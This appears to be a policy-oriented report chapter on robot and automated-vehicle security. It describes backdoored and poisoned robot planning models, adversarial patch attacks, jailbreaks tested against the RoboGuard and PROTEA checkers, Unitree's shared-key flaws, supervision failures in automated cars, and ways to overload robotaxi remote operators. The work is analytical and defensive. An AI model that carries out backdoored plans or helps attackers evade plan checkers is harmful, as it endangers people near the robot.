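The attack score gives partial credit. For a target of three steps (find knife, grab knife, cut hand), a plan with only the first two scores two-thirds, although it hurts nobody. Every incomplete plan loses at least a third of a point, so a score of 97.3% means that at least 91.9% of the plans contained the whole attack.

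A buyer would struggle to find the backdoor by trying random words. When the researchers planted ten triggers chosen by older methods, other words set off the attack up to 71.6% of the time. With their own method of choosing triggers, this fell to 2.5%. Testing the model on ordinary tasks wouldn't help much either. In a household simulator, the five models completed slightly more tasks on average with the backdoor than without it. Results on individual tasks varied widely in both directions, so a drop on one task would not prove that someone had tampered with the model.

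In a physical demonstration by Al Nahian and colleagues, described in Popular Science (2026), a robot went for a plastic hand instead of an apple. This shows that a robot can carry out such a plan, but not how often it would succeed in a real kitchen. The team tested only household tasks, did not test proprietary models, and left defences to later work.

Vision-language-action models can have backdoors too. The trigger in *State Backdoor* (2026) is the starting position of the robot's arm, which a filter for suspicious text would not detect. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made robots carry out a different, multi-step task by poisoning only 1% of the training data. They tested four models on standard benchmarks and reported that their attack worked better than earlier ones. Such an attack is more dangerous than one that only makes a robot fail, because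 the attacker chooses what the robot does.

### Printed patches

An attacker without access to a model's training data can still disrupt a robot by placing a picture in front of its camera. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) describes tests on a real industrial arm run by OpenVLA, an open model. The researchers mounted a printed patch, 18 centimetres square, in the robot's workspace. Across 50 trials per condition, the arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another.

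These effects are large, but a failed task does not necessarily injure anyone. Even without the patch, the arm failed 28% of the time on the easier task, so it was already too unreliable to depend on near people.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports a score of 79.3% for a patch attack made without access to the model's internal workings. The same measure gave 23.5% for a robot that nobody had attacked and 39.5% for one with a harmless patch in view, so the attack pattern itself added about 40 percentage points, half the reported score. In a demonstration on a real arm, the patch moved the arm to a chosen position and held it there until someone removed the patch. An attacker could use this to stop a robot at a bad moment, or to hold its gripper where someone is about to put a hand.

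### Unitree's shared keys

Taking over a robot's computer is often easier than fooling its language model. In September 2025, Makris, who later hijacked the Yarbo mower, and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Unitree robots. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), a nearby attacker could gain complete control of two models of robot dog and two humanoids. A hijacked robot could then attack others within Bluetooth range, so the attack might spread by itself. The robots relied on encryption keys built into their software, and Makris had published those keys in July.

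MITRE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, traces the problem to firmware that all four models share. According to the survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), Unitree's humanoids and robot dogs also share cloud services, so flaws in one are relevant to the other.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, Unitree, in May 2025, but by July it had stopped replying. They went public on 20 September. Nine days later the company said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to owners soon. Makris was particularly concerned that police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing a Go2. He said the police had ignored his attempts to warn them.

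In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) reported that Unitree's G1 humanoid sent data from its sensors and services to outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying the operator, but they also called its security architecture the most mature they had seen in commercial robotics. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) gave the G1 a B+ after more than 500 attempts failed to break one layer of its encryption. An intruder could still get in without breaking that layer if every robot has the same Bluetooth keys.

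Unitree handled the next report much better. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes new flaws that the researcher Olivier Laflamme found in the G1. The company's cloud service would decrypt a robot's key for anyone with a free account, without checking who owned the robot. Unitree fixed that flaw within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000. The flaws in the robot's firmware are harder to fix. Laflamme showed that the attack could pass from one robot to another, but he had only two robots in one room, so nobody knows how far it would spread in a warehouse.

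Some consumer robots have even weaker protection. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), a separate study with the same main title, found that a window-cleaning robot accepted 16 commands, including motor commands, from any nearby device without authentication. These robots cling to glass, sometimes several storeys up.

### Checking each plan with RoboGuard

One measure that regulators could require is a check on every plan before the robot acts. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built a checker called RoboGuard. The designer first writes general rules, such as not harming people. A separate language model, which never sees the user's request, then applies the rules to the robot's current map. If the map shows a person in the corridor, a general rule against harm might become "do not go to the corridor". The model writes each constraint φ in a formal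 language, and the software combines them:

φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a plan has to satisfy every constraint. Conventional software checks the plan against φ_safe and replaces the plan if it breaks a constraint. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies φ_safe, whatever the attacked model proposed. They don't prove that φ_safe is right, so the plan could still harm someone if the language model left out a constraint.

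Each attack was tested 210 times, using 70 harmful requests in each of three simulated environments. An informed attacker here is one who developed the attack against the robot while RoboGuard was running.

| Attack | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, not informed about RoboGuard | 92.3% | 2.3% |
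| RoboPAIR, informed, sees only the checker's inputs and outputs | not tested | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, informed, also sees the checker's internal state and the map | not tested | 5.2% |

This is the strongest result discussed here for any defence of language-model robots, because the researchers let the attacker adapt. Still, 5.2% of the 210 tests is about 11, and an attacker who finds one request that works can use it again. The checker also needs a capable model that reasons step by step. In one set of environments, removing that reasoning raised the failure rate from 4.3% to 12.8%.

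In tests on a real Jackal robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests and let the robot complete all ten safe tasks. These samples are so small that, at 95% confidence, RoboGuard could still miss up to 8% of harmful requests and block up to 26% of safe ones. The safe tasks were also easy, such as finding objects and inspecting harmless places. None required the robot to use a knife near a person, where a checker would have to distinguish cooking from an attack.

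RoboGuard depends on an accurate map. In one real test, the researchers asked the robot to find a person and run into them. The map showed nobody at first, so RoboGuard allowed the robot to explore and added the necessary constraint once the robot detected a person. If an attacker used a patch to hide the person from the camera, RoboGuard would have no basis for adding that constraint. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say that perception needs its own safeguards.

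### PROTEA and the cost of false alarms

PROTEA, by the Binghamton University group that developed MuTRAP, uses a language model to judge the robot's plan. It removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room, then examines the plan one step at a time while keeping track of what has changed. This tracking matters because a normally safe step, such as throwing away a cardboard box, can be harmful if the robot has just put someone's medicine in the box.

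*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six language models could identify malicious robot plans, made by adding harmful steps to ordinary household plans, sometimes with five or more harmless steps between them. When the models read the whole plan at once, the best caught 95.5% of the malicious plans and the worst caught 50.7%. Checking step by step helped the weaker models but made three of the better ones worse, because they caught about as many attacks as before but raised many more false alarms, for example when a robot approached a rubbish bin.

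Altaweel and colleagues report precision, the share of alarms that were correct, and recall, the share of malicious plans caught. A robot's owner would also want to know how many harmless plans the judge blocks. One can work this out as

recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (malicious plans ÷ harmless plans).

These are the results for the three better models, assuming equal numbers of malicious and harmless plans.

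| Judge | Malicious plans caught, whole plan | Malicious plans caught, step by step | Harmless plans blocked, whole plan | Harmless plans blocked, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 10% | 22% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 3% | 28% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 7% | 43% |

The last two columns would double if there were twice as many malicious plans as harmless ones. Even a 7% false alarm rate is high in a home where attacks are rare. If one plan in 1,000 were malicious, Grok-3-mini would raise about 76 false alarms for every attack it caught, and most owners would soon turn it off.

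The tests did not include an attacker who knew about PROTEA and wrote plans to deceive it. The six categories of harm, which include fire, poisoning and cruelty to animals, also leave out direct assault on a person, even though the group's own demonstration involved a knife and a hand. A judge that can detect poisoned coffee would probably still flag "cut hand".

Neither plan checker suits a robot run entirely by a vision-language-action model, because such a model can turn images into movements without writing a plan. A law that required plan checks could therefore fail to protect the robots that attackers target with printed patches.

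### Measures that don't depend on the model

Other measures don't depend on having a plan to read. Nobody appears to have measured how often they block harmless tasks, so the third column is a judgement based on how each measure works.

| Measure | What it can stop | Harmless tasks it blocks | Tests against an informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and force limits in hardware | Hard blows, whatever attack causes them | Any work that needs more speed or force | Apparently none published for these robots |
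| Authenticated commands | Commands from strangers | Few, mainly when an owner loses access | Researchers got round Unitree's |
| Signed updates | Software or models altered after signing | Unofficial repairs and modifications | Apparently none published for these robots |
| Physical stop | Any attack, if someone reaches the button in time | None until someone presses it | Yarbo's failed because a remote command could undo it |

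A simple collision formula shows what a speed limit achieves. If the robot hits someone at speed v, the peak force is roughly

F = v × √(μk),

where μ is the effective mass of the robot's arm and the body part combined, and k is the stiffness of the body part. With μ at 8 kilograms and k at 25,000 newtons per metre, an arm moving at 1 metre per second hits with about 447 newtons. At 0.25 metres per second the force is 112 newtons, about the weight of 11 kilograms. Spread over 10 square centimetres, that would probably be no worse than a hard push. The edge of a knife might touch only 0.05 square centimetres, and the pressure would be 200 times as high. Speed limits therefore need rules about tools as well, such as a guard on the blade.

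The limit also has to be one that the main computer can't change. Laflamme warned that someone who hijacked a G1, which weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms), could disable its collision detection. Such a limit, built into the motor electronics, would still work after that kind of attack.

Authentication would have stopped strangers from commanding the window cleaner. It does not protect against a printed patch or an authorised user with a jailbreak. A robot can also have encryption without adequate authentication, as Unitree's experience shows. A useful mandate would require a different key for each robot and a check that the person requesting access owns the robot.

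Signed updates let a robot reject software that the manufacturer hasn't approved. If the robot also checks its models each time it starts, it can detect one that an intruder has replaced. But if the manufacturer unknowingly signs a soft prompt that contains a backdoor, the signature will be valid. Companies need to secure the training process too, as Comiter argued in 2019.

### What the standards require

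ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part on the robot and another on the whole installation, including tools and barriers. The 2025 edition, the first major revision since 2011, clarifies the requirements for functional safety and incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share space with people, including limits on contact force. A robot under manual control at reduced speed may move no faster than 0.25 metres per second, the lower speed in the collision example. The robot must also have an emergency stop.

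The new edition of ISO 10218 covers cybersecurity only where it affects safety. This scope is sensible for a safety standard, and it should make manufacturers consider whether an intruder could change a robot's speed limit. They still need other standards, such as IEC 62443, for detailed security engineering. ISO 10218 sets no minimum level of resistance to jailbreaks or adversarial patches.

Its scope also excludes consumer products and robots for police or military use, so it doesn't cover a Go2 in a living room or on police patrol, although the same flaw could affect both. The World Economic Forum's *AI is interacting with the real world* counts more than 30 safety and security standards that apply to AI-controlled machines, most of them written for predictable systems without AI. It calls for hardware-enforced limits and for mechanical overrides that work independently of the AI. Manufacturers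 selling in Europe must also deal with the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, which overlap. More standards won't help much if a company can't tell which ones cover a robot that works in both a factory and a shop.

### When stopping makes a robot fall

An industrial arm bolted to the floor normally has a safe state, in which its brakes lock and it stays where it is. A humanoid robot has to keep adjusting its joints to remain upright, so it falls if someone cuts the power.

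Some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), according to Popular Science. Imagine one as a stiff rod 1.7 metres tall with its weight spread evenly. Toppling over releases

90 × 9.81 × 0.85 ≈ 750 joules,

and the head reaches the floor at about 7 metres per second. The slow arm in the collision example carries only about 0.25 joules, so cutting the power could release 3,000 times as much energy as the movement it was meant to prevent. It would also give attackers another weapon. If they could trigger the emergency stop remotely, they could wait until the robot was carrying a load down a flight of stairs.

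Machine safety standards already allow for a controlled stop, in which a machine comes to rest under power and then switches off. A humanoid could crouch or sit down before losing power. But this requires a working controller, which the attacker may have taken over. A separate, simple computer with its own balance sensors should therefore control the crouch. This is an application of runtime assurance. Crouching also takes time, so a robot that walks at 1 metre per second and needs one second to crouch could still hit someone 2.7 metres away if it topples at the last moment.

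Mechanical design can help when the controller fails. Popular Science reports that the German company Neura Robotics is designing its humanoids to collapse in on themselves if their joints break and they can't balance. Folding downwards keeps the robot from falling full length onto someone, though a person right next to it could still be hurt. Until such designs are proven, barriers and distance are safer than a stop button.

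ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively, on legs or on wheels. Work began in 2025, and ISO does not appear to have published the standard as of early October 2026. Companies are therefore putting humanoids into workplaces before there is an agreed test of how they should stop. The standard should require manufacturers to demonstrate a stop while the robot is walking, carrying a load and under attack, because sitting down from a standstill is the easiest case.

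### How much danger the experiments show

Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that these attacks will injure many people soon. The kitchen robot had a plastic knife, and several of the striking percentages measure failed tasks or written plans. Many attacks also need special access. The MuTRAP attacker must poison the training and later get a trigger word into a request, and someone who can do both may have easier ways to cause harm. A person close enough to place a patch beside a robot could often hurt somebody without using the robot.

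When robots share components, an attacker can do the difficult work once and reuse it. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) tested one method of making adversarial patches on five robot models and reported that patches could work on models other than the one used to design them. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) describes backdoors meant to survive when a company retrains a model for its own robots. If such backdoors survive reliably outside the laboratory, a backdoor in one model posted on a public website could end up in products from many manufacturers.

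The evidence of risk from shared firmware is stronger, because researchers have already taken control of real products through such firmware. Suppose a hijacked robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seriously injuring someone before its owner stops it. Hijacking one robot is then a small risk, but hijacking 50,000 at once would cause about five serious injuries, and the attacker could use the same method on all of them.

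Sceptics are probably right that most robot owners face little risk from adversarial patches or trigger words today. Manufacturers and regulators should worry more about shared keys and firmware, which put a whole fleet at risk.

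## Human supervision of automated cars

RoboGuard and PROTEA use software to catch a robot's bad plans. Makers of automated cars have more often given that job to a person, who may sit behind the wheel or in a distant control room. How much the person has to do depends on the car's level of automation, as defined by the engineering body SAE International. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car needs no driver within a limited area, though a remote operator may still help it.

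### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The crash was an accident, so it shows how a human supervisor can fail even without an attacker making the job harder. The car was a modified Volvo XC90, driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h) with one Uber employee in the driver's seat.

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB used data from the car to reconstruct the last few seconds before the collision.

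| Seconds before impact | How the system classified the pedestrian | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere at first, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Nowhere or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere at first, then along the next lane |
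| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected her in plenty of time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

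The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and, as designed, did not brake. Uber's engineers had added a one-second pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the pause the software checked the hazard again and the operator was supposed to take over, but the car gave her no warning. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision completely. It couldn't, so the car sounded an alert and began a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact.

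Removing the pause would probably not have been enough. The software also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking within that limit, starting 1.2 seconds before impact, would have reduced the collision speed only from 39 mph to about 35 mph.

Volvo's own emergency braking might have done much better, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, a car with this braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre got similar results with a real car and a dummy on a test track.

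The operator was the remaining safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked after it.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react. The lower figure is for a driver who noticed her only when the car came out of a bend, 3.9 seconds and 74 metres before the impact. It is slightly cautious because it subtracts the full 2.1 seconds that the car needed to stop, and a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance than one moving at a constant speed. The car could stop in about 21 metres, so the driver could have travelled for another 53 metres, or about 2.7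 seconds, before braking.

The Board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause but also faulted Uber's safety culture. The company had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It filmed the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, in less than a year it had caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, so managers had good reason to suspect that others were doing the same.

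Uber later put a second person back in each car, kept Volvo's braking switched on and installed a camera that alerts both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. A rule that only names a supervisor can therefore determine who is blamed without making the machine safer.

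### Falling vigilance and misplaced trust

The operator broke a clear rule, but lapses of attention are common among people who monitor machines. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved in regular steps and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, people were worse at noticing a machine's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied, and the difference appeared after about 20 minutes. The NTSB notes that people are also worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. A supervisor may therefore become less useful as the car improves.

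Some invented figures show why this matters for security.

| Per million miles | Less reliable car | More reliable car |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failures | 1,000 | 100 |
| Failures the supervisor misses | 5% | 50% |
| Accidents from ordinary failures | 50 | 50 |
| Attacks | 10 | 10 |
| Attacks the supervisor misses | 0.5 | 5 |

The second car fails a tenth as often, but its bored supervisor misses ten times the share of failures, so the number of ordinary accidents stays the same. However, ten times as many attacks succeed, because an attacker can keep attacking at the same rate when the car becomes more reliable. The effect in practice is probably smaller, and nobody seems to have measured it for attacks. Even so, a supervisor who has handled ordinary faults well may not handle attacks equally well.

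Automation bias is a different problem, because it affects people who are paying attention. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. At the end, the automated car failed to avoid an obstacle, either a stationary car or a large bag. Twenty-one of the 76 hit it while looking at it. Many had expected the car to avoid it. A camera that tracks where drivers are looking would not have detected this problem.

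### How long a takeover takes

Even a driver who is willing to intervene needs time to look up, understand the situation and act. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined the results of 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. At 120 km/h a car travels 33.3 metres a second, so it covers

33.3 × 2.7 ≈ 90 metres

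before the driver does anything. Braking at 8 metres per second squared then takes another 69 metres. An average driver therefore needs about 160 metres to stop, more than the length of a football pitch.

An attentive driver in Tempe would also have had about 2.7 seconds to respond after the bend. An average response would have come just in time, and a slightly slower one would have led to a low-speed collision.

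Takeover times vary widely around the average. According to the abstract of *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, drivers respond faster when the situation is urgent, when they have already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request comes as a sound or vibration. They respond more slowly when holding a device or doing another visual task. Experiments with repeated takeovers may therefore overstate how quickly drivers would respond on an ordinary commute.

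Martens and Zhang (2020) add in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that the meta-analysis used average times, while collisions happen to unusually slow drivers. A designer who allows 2.7 seconds for a takeover would leave many drivers without enough time. The meta-analysis also measured only how quickly people took over, not how well they then drove.

The figures are most useful when the car detects that it needs help, which it may not do if its perception is attacked. If a false sign or a hidden obstacle causes the model to misread the scene, the software may treat the road as normal, and the driver has to notice the mistake unaided. This happened without an attack in Tempe, where the alert came far too late to be useful.

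### Driver monitoring and the Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot provides much more evidence about ordinary drivers. It is a Level 2 system, so its drivers must watch the road at all times. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially said to have been in use (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. These frontal crashes killed 14 people.

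For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react, nearly twice the average takeover time. Investigators also found from vehicle data that in 82% of 135 incidents, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were paying attention, which relied heavily on detecting force on the steering wheel. NHTSA concluded that Tesla had a weak system for keeping drivers engaged but let them use Autopilot very freely. Autopilot also resisted manual steering and switched off its own steering when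 the driver overcame the resistance, which could discourage drivers from helping to steer.

The crash files can't show how dangerous Autopilot is overall. They leave out crashes that drivers prevented, and Tesla doesn't learn of every crash. Its cars mostly report crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes in the United States. The files are much better evidence that a person in the driver's seat may not be supervising.

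In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars for a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) divides the update into five parts. It made some warnings larger and checked drivers' attention more strictly near traffic lights and stop signs and just after they switched Autopilot on. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week. Drivers could also choose a simpler way to switch the system on and off, which made it clearer when the car had stopped steering.

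By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the cars, almost 99%, had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Manufacturers can therefore change safety software quickly without asking owners to visit a dealer, but this figure doesn't measure whether drivers became more attentive.

NHTSA had doubts about the remedy from the beginning. *EA22002 Close Resume* ended the original investigation because Tesla had recalled the cars, but the agency opened a new one at the same time to find out whether the recall had worked. It had already found 20 crashes involving updated cars. When its testers covered the camera inside the car, the update made no difference to when the warnings began. Existing owners could choose whether to adopt the simpler way of switching Autopilot on, and they could reverse that choice even while driving.

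Twenty crashes don't prove that the remedy failed without data on the distance driven, which NHTSA has requested from Tesla. NHTSA opened this second investigation in April 2024 (*RQ24009 Open Resume*) and does not appear to have published a conclusion as of early October 2026. It is also investigating Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving system separately. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that in March 2026 the agency moved the Full Self-Driving investigation to a stage that often precedes a recall and widened it to about 3.2 million vehicles.

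Drivers also learn to get around attention monitors without paying attention. Some Tesla owners hung weights on the steering wheel to imitate a hand. In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, drivers using Autopilot learned how the reminders worked and did other things between them. Cameras that track the driver's eyes are harder to get around and should be compulsory in any car that needs constant supervision. But Victor's experiment shows that these cameras can't detect a driver's misplaced trust in the car.

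### Crashes that supervisors prevented

Supervisors can still prevent collisions. In 2020 Matthew Schwall and colleagues at Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, published data from more than 6 million miles of automated driving, nearly all with trained operators in the cars. The cars had 18 collisions or other contacts. The researchers also simulated what would have happened if the operators had not taken over, and found another 29. On those figures, the operators prevented about three in five of the contacts that would otherwise have happened.

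This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from the company itself and depends on how well the simulation predicted other people's behaviour. Most of the contacts would have been minor. The operators were trained employees who knew they were testing an unfinished system, so a commuter whose car has worked perfectly for two years would probably do worse. Uber's operators were trained too, which suggests that supervision works best when the employer also monitors the operators.

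### Remote supervision and the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. When the software cannot confidently handle a situation, the car can request guidance from a remote operator, who responds while the car continues to do the driving. This arrangement, usually called remote assistance, avoids the danger of steering a fast car over a mobile connection, but one operator can serve many cars only if they don't all need help at the same time.

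In December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but requests for confirmation arrived faster than the operators could answer them, and some waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo temporarily suspended its service and instructed its cars to pull over.

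Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). An inspector who tested a single Waymo car at a dark junction might therefore have found nothing wrong.

The staffing problem is easy to calculate. On average,

operators needed = requests a minute × minutes to answer each one.

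If a fleet of 1,000 cars makes 10 requests a minute and each takes an operator half a minute, the fleet keeps 10 × 0.5 = 5 operators busy. If a power cut makes every car send one request within five minutes, the rate rises to 200 a minute and the company needs 200 × 0.5 = 100 operators to avoid a queue.

| Operators on duty | Requests answered a minute | Time to answer all 1,000 | Wait for the last car |
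|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 100 minutes | 95 minutes |
| 20 | 40 | 25 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 100 | 200 | 5 minutes | Almost none |

Even on a normal day, five operators would be too few, because requests don't arrive at regular intervals. With eight, about one request in six would still have to wait, according to a standard queueing formula. Real cars may need much more help than these. In 2023 the chief executive of Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, said that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. A fleet of 1,000 such cars would keep 20 to 40 operators busy in normal operation.

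Stopped cars can also create more requests. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators might have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately. If every two requests cause one more, an initial 1,000 requests eventually become 2,000, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, and 20 operators need 50 minutes to answer them.

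### How an attacker could cause a surge

A power cut is hard for an attacker to cause, but there are easier ways to make robotaxis request help. The attacker only needs to create a situation the car's software can't interpret with confidence, without making the car do anything dangerous. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco stopped robotaxis, one at a time, by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Someone who could falsify a shared traffic feed or interfere with a city's traffic lights could make hundreds of cars request help at once, because they all run the same software and would probably respond in the same way.

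A surge could hurt people indirectly by blocking ambulances and fire engines. It could also hide a second attack, because an operator with hundreds of requests waiting has little time to examine each one and may approve a dangerous movement that would look suspicious on a quiet day. Jamming the mobile network in one district would have a similar effect, since the cars there could not reach the operators. An intruder might also falsify what operators see on their screens, a danger that industrial plants face too.

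After the outage, Waymo began giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. This is a sensible response to an ordinary emergency and should reduce requests for help, but it also removes some human checks and makes the cars depend more on the outage information being genuine. A safer design would require a car to confirm the outage with its own cameras before asking for less help. It would also let a stranded car move slowly out of the way without permission, as long as a separate system could stop it from hitting anyone.

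### What the rules require

UN regulations treat drivers differently depending on whether they may look away from the road. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, but an amendment has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h since 2023. The car has to check that the driver is in the seat, wearing a belt and available to take over. The driver counts as available only if at least two checks, such as for blinking or use of the controls, have confirmed it in the last 30 seconds.

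When the system reaches its limits, it prompts the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, it must normally keep driving for at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop the car. Ten seconds is almost four times the average response time in the meta-analysis, so it gives many slow drivers time to respond. At 130 km/h the car covers 361 metres in that time. The protection depends on the system detecting that it has a problem, which an attack on its cameras may prevent.

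Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, applies to Level 2 systems like Autopilot. The driver remains responsible, and the car must monitor whether the driver is engaged. If the driver looks away for about five seconds, the car must give a warning, make it more insistent if the driver doesn't respond, and eventually slow down and stop. If the driver repeatedly fails to pay attention, the car must disable the system for the rest of the journey. Later amendments allow some hands-free driving on motorways, which makes it even more important to monitor the driver's eyes. These rules address several weaknesses that NHTSA found in Autopilot, but they don't apply in the United States.

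In September 2025, China's industry ministry published a draft compulsory standard for driver assistance, which is planned to take effect in 2027. It would require cars to monitor drivers' hands and eyes, and to restrict drivers who keep ignoring warnings. The draft followed a crash in March 2025 that killed three people in a Xiaomi SU7. The car's system had warned the driver of an obstacle only a few seconds before the impact.

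UNECE has also prepared a broader regulation for self-driving cars. Its working group on automated vehicles approved a draft in January 2026 and sent it to the main vehicle forum, which was due to vote in June. Under the draft, a manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe enough, and authorities check it through audits and tests. The manufacturer must then report on how the cars perform in use. This approach could cover remote assistance well if authorities insist on evidence about what happens when remote operators are overloaded or unreachable.

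UN regulations mainly cover vehicle approval, so national and local laws set most of the duties of remote operators. Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles requires a human technical supervisor who can switch off a vehicle's automated driving and approve manoeuvres the vehicle proposes. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 provides for the licensing of companies that run cars without a responsible driver on board. UN Regulation 155 covers the security of a car's outside connections, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets general duties of human oversight for high-risk AI. None of these rules sets a ratio of operators to cars.

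After the San Francisco outage, Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that authorities need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote operators (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). A fixed ratio of operators to cars would be easy to check but quickly out of date, since better cars need less help. A regulator would learn more from an unannounced exercise. It could send the control room several hundred simulated requests within five minutes, including a few that no operator should approve, and measure how long the cars wait and how many of the dangerous requests are approved. For cars with drivers, the equivalent is an unannounced failure on a test track, because a driver would get no warning of an attack on the cameras.

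## Allied guidance on AI in industrial control systems

People also supervise power stations, waterworks and factories, mostly through screens in a control room, and some of these plants now use AI. On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies published advice on adding AI safely. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Australia's cyber security centre wrote the advice with the FBI, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

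CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance for companies that own or run critical infrastructure. It focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents, which are programs that can make decisions and act on them. BP, Cisco and several security companies contributed. Their experience probably made the advice more practical, but some of them sell the kind of monitoring it recommends.

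### Where plants use AI

The agencies sort uses of AI with the Purdue Model, a common way of dividing a plant's equipment and networks into levels. Level 0 is the machinery, and the highest levels are the company's office computers.

| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | They supply data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small models detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a known safe state |
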